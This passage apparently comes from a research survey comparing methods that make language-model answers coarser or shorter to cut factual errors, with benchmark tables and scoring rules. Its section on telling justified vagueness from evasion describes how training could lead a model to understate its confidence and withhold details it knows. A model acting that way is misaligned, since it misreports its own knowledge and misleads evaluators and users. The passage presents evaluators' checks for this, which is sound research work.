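| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 → 7.5 | 35.6% | 14.0 → 12.5 | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 44.6 | 26.3% | 36.4 → 29.0 | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 → 59.0 | 16.8% | 32.4 → 27.9 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 → 40.3 | 14.2% | 15.8 → 14.0 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 → 41.1 | 10.5% | 30.3 → 27.3 | 9.9% |
| **Average reduction** | | **20.7%** | | **13.2%** |

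The largest percentage improvement, 35.6% for GPT-5.2, is a difference of about 4 points, while the 26.3% for gpt-oss-120b is a difference of 16. The area also gives as much weight to settings that keep a tenth of the information as to settings that keep nine tenths, though few people would use the former.

The test compared Selective Abstraction with seven alternatives, including deletion. The closest alternative let the model rewrite each doubtful claim once, without a ladder. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by 7.1% on FActScore and 8.3% on LongFact relative to that alternative, although it did very slightly worse for gpt-oss-120b on FActScore.

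The other five alternatives produce a single edited answer instead of a curve, so the researchers compared error rates at the same level of retained information. They were revising the whole answer once, revising it repeatedly, instructing the model to match its detail to its uncertainty as it writes, a version of DRAG for long answers, and having the model verify its own draft. Their error rates averaged 4 to 26 percentage points higher. Adding a confidence threshold to the prompt for two of these methods had no consistent effect, which fits Moon's finding that models barely respond to a threshold stated in words.

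On ten biographies, the ladder method raised gpt-oss-120b's average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds, even though many of the steps ran in parallel.

### Choosing a threshold, and trusting the ratings

Users care about the error rate, so Goren and colleagues developed a procedure that finds a threshold for a given error rate. It uses practice prompts and a checker to find, for each claim in the answers, the lowest threshold at which the method's output is correct. This is 0 if the original claim was right. For a target of 10% errors, the procedure picks the value that about 90% of these thresholds do not exceed. Over 500 runs on each benchmark, the average error rate came close to the target. Thresholds chosen on LongFact also transferred to biographies, though less well.

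The mathematical guarantee behind this procedure counts omitted claims as correct, because a claim that is false at every level of the ladder can only be fixed by removing it. The error rate among the remaining claims can therefore exceed the target. If 40 of 100 claims are removed and 10 of the other 60 are false, the answer meets a 10% target, but about 17% of the claims a reader sees are wrong.

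The method also depends on the confidence ratings. On gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the researchers compared three ways of obtaining them:

- When the model stated a number, a true claim had a 74% chance of getting a higher rating than a false one.
- When the rating came from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of the claim, the chance was 69%.
- When the model judged the claim true or false and the rating was its probability for "true", the chance was only 35%, worse than tossing a coin.

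The area under the curve was 44.3 with the first rating method, 52.3 with the second and 69.4 with the third. Coarsening still beat deletion with the second, so its advantage doesn't depend on having the best ratings, but both coarsening and deletion do worse when the ratings are poor.

### Whether the edited answers are more useful

Fewer errors don't guarantee a better answer. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 compare 100 edited answers with the originals, three times each, without telling it which was which. The majority verdict favoured the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25. Most of this evidence therefore comes from a language model's judgments rather than readers'.

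The result also varied greatly between models. With gpt-oss-120b, the edited answer won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. With GPT-5.2, it won 3 and lost 12, although GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage reduction in area on biographies. In many of those losses, the two answers were about equally correct and the original was more specific or complete. Making claims vaguer prevents fewer errors when a model makes few to begin with, so a threshold that suits a weak model may only remove useful detail from a strong model's answers.

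The method can be even less helpful when a question has no factual answer. One test prompt was a question about why a friend had not replied to messages for three days after a small argument. At first, gpt-oss-120b answered that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. With a threshold of 90, it wrote that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

### A single coarser version of each claim

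*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* describes a simpler method that keeps each claim, replaces it with one coarser version, or leaves it out. A separate program scores how well the evidence supports each version, so the choice doesn't depend on the model's own confidence. If the evidence shows that two parties signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the method keeps the city and drops the year.

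A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form. Leaving a claim out scores 0, and stating an unsupported claim in either form scores −1. The original version is therefore worth stating if it has more than a 50% chance of being supported, and the coarser version if its chance exceeds 62.5%. If the coarser version is certain to be supported, the original is better only when its chance exceeds 80%.

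The researchers applied several policies to the same set of GPT-5.4 answers, which covered all 2,280 LongFact prompts. For the calibrated version, they used separate prompts to choose the thresholds that scored highest while keeping a cautious estimate of the error rate at or below 10%.

| Policy | Claims left | Supported | Specificity retained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answers unchanged | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
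| Give each answer whole or not at all | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, preset thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | **0.913** |
| Always make the right choice | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Deleting doubtful claims raised the score by 0.056 over the unchanged answers, and adding the option to replace them with coarser claims raised it by another 0.011.

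Since a coarser claim retains 0.6 instead of 1, the table also shows how many claims each policy made coarser. The calibrated thresholds coarsened about 260 claims and removed 620. The preset thresholds coarsened about 2,100, although the evidence justified coarsening only about 250. Even allowing for errors that remained, well over 1,700 claims became vaguer than necessary. Precision does not reflect this, because the preset thresholds had the highest share of supported claims of any real policy.

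Even perfect choices would have required deleting about 650 of the 900 unsupported claims, because their coarser versions were unsupported too. A longer series of progressively coarser versions, like the one for Earhart's birth date, might have included a supported version of some of these claims.

### Shortening an answer to order

*Factuality on Demand* trains a model to meet a required level of accuracy by leaving details out rather than making them coarser. Mistral 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, and GPT-4 split the biographies into claims. The researchers removed the claims in which Mistral had the lowest confidence until the share of true claims reached a target, and repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%. They trained Mistral on most of the results, so that it would write the version matching the target stated in a request.

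The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the target.

| | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the request, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the request, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Without training, stating the target did not help. After training, the model met the strictest target more often than the easier ones, probably because it wrote much less at that setting. The confidence ratings may explain part of the poor compliance, since the researchers took them from the probability of "True", the measure that did worse than chance for gpt-oss-120b. Their measure of informativeness also counts all claims, true or false, so inventing facts would raise it.

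*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The researchers used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning on 5,000 questions, and labelled a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and softening or omitting the rest. They trained the model to write the labels as it reasons and then give the more cautious answer.

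The table shows average precision and coverage on five benchmarks before and after this training.

| Model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 64.1% | 75.0% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% → 65.3% | 63.2% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Precision rose for every model. Coverage fell for the Qwen models and rose for the Llama models, which had to learn to reason before this training began. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, much more than the drop in coverage suggests. Coverage is capped, as in F1@K, so an answer that exceeds the target can lose the surplus without changing the score.

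The labels influence what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed some labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and they grew shorter when the change was reversed. The best results came from labelling a step reliable if at least 40% to 50% of its claims had support, so half the claims in a "reliable" step could be unsupported. Under the rule for penalizing errors, a 40% cutoff suits someone who thinks an error does two thirds as much harm as a true claim does good.

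### Training a model to match detail to confidence

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose the right level of detail without editing a draft. Their main test covers when and where famous people were born and died. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies disagreed about the day and month of Einstein's birth but agreed on 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If too few replies agreed, it learned to answer "I don't know".

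Their score gives 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong answer and between 0 and 1 for a right one, depending on how specific it is. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years, and a right answer earns

log(1000/*y*)/log(1000 · 365)

where *y* is the length in years of the period that the answer leaves open. An exact day earns 1, a month 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A model that is 95% sure of the year should give the exact day only if it is more than 73% sure of that too.

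A trained model could score better just by becoming vaguer about everything. To test for this, Ellinger and Groh took the original model's answers and reduced them all to the same level of detail, such as the year or the country. They chose the level that scored best on the test questions, which gave this method an unfair advantage. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Dates: original | Dates: best single level | Dates: trained | Places: original | Places: best single level | Places: trained |
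|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | **3.5** | −34.1 | −7.8 | **9.5** |
| Ministral 3, 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | **29.6** | −12.0 | −4.0 | **4.8** |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | **37.5** | −19.3 | −7.8 | **12.5** |
| Gemma 4, 31B | −2.6 | **29.9** | 15.5 | **19.2** | **19.2** | 16.5 |

The three smaller models beat the best single level of detail, though LFM barely did so on dates. Gemma, the largest, did not. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the benefit of training on dates, because LFM was right 87% of the time when it gave only the century, compared with 56% after training. But the century alone gives very little information about when somebody was born.

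On other kinds of questions, the models also became vaguer more often where they had been less confident. Ellinger and Groh compared the questions on which the original model had been least confident with those on which it had been most confident. According to a language-model judge, the odds that training had made the answer coarser were higher for the least-confident group in every test, from 1.3 times as high for LFM to 11 times as high for Qwen.

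A model can repeat the same wrong year in all 20 replies, so agreement among them doesn't guarantee that they are true. The training also made Gemma less likely to abstain. On one set of questions, its answer got worse after training in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of these it gave a wrong answer where it had previously abstained.

### Telling justified vagueness from evasion

An evaluator who sees "Marsh was born in England" can ask the model for the town.

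Suppose a model should name a person's birth town whenever it is more than 75% sure, but gives only the country in 40 of 100 biographies. An evaluator can't tell from the text alone whether the model knew those 40 towns, so the evaluator asks for them directly. If the model names 12 correctly, it was right to be vague in most of these cases. If it names 36 correctly, it could have given most of them in the biographies.

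A total of 12 or 36 can still mix towns the model has learned well with towns it guessed. Asking each question 20 times would separate them. If vagueness reflects uncertainty about the town, the replies should disagree on the town but agree on the country. Ellinger and Groh's comparison of confident and unconfident questions provides another check. If vague answers are equally common in both groups, doubt can't be the explanation.

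A model trained to be vague in biographies may also be vague when asked directly. A developer can question the version from before the training instead, but outsiders rarely have access to it. They could ask the model to pick the right town from a list. Ellinger and Groh use such a test, with 20 wrong options, when preparing some of their training data, but they caution that recognising an answer doesn't prove that a model could have produced it unaided.

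If low confidence excuses vagueness, training could teach a model to report less confidence than its accuracy warrants, so the confidence ratings need checking too. The evaluator can check how many of the claims that the model rated at about 60% confidence are true. If 90% are, the ratings are too low, and the vagueness based on them is unjustified.

None of these checks shows why a particular claim is vague. A writer sometimes gives only the year because the reader doesn't need the day.

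### Reporting both numbers

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* warns that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy. The warning applies to any measure that counts only errors. The most cautious version of Cukor's biography has an error rate of 17%, which would be respectable for a small model if the biography had not lost 82% of its information. Measuring only retained information is no better, since the original biography retains 100% and is mostly false.

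Error rate and retained information can mislead even when reported together. Goren and colleagues count false claims as information, so an editor who deletes only the eight errors in Answer A lowers retained information to 80% without losing a true claim. Retained information also compares a text only with the model's own first draft. If that draft is Answer B, which is already vague, leaving it unchanged gives an error rate of 2.5% and retained information of 100%.

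*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* deals with the first problem by also reporting supported specificity, which gives no credit for unsupported detail. This measure still starts from the draft's own claims, so it doesn't solve the second problem. To compare two systems, an evaluator needs a standard that neither system's draft can change, such as the total content of the true claims or coverage of a shared list.
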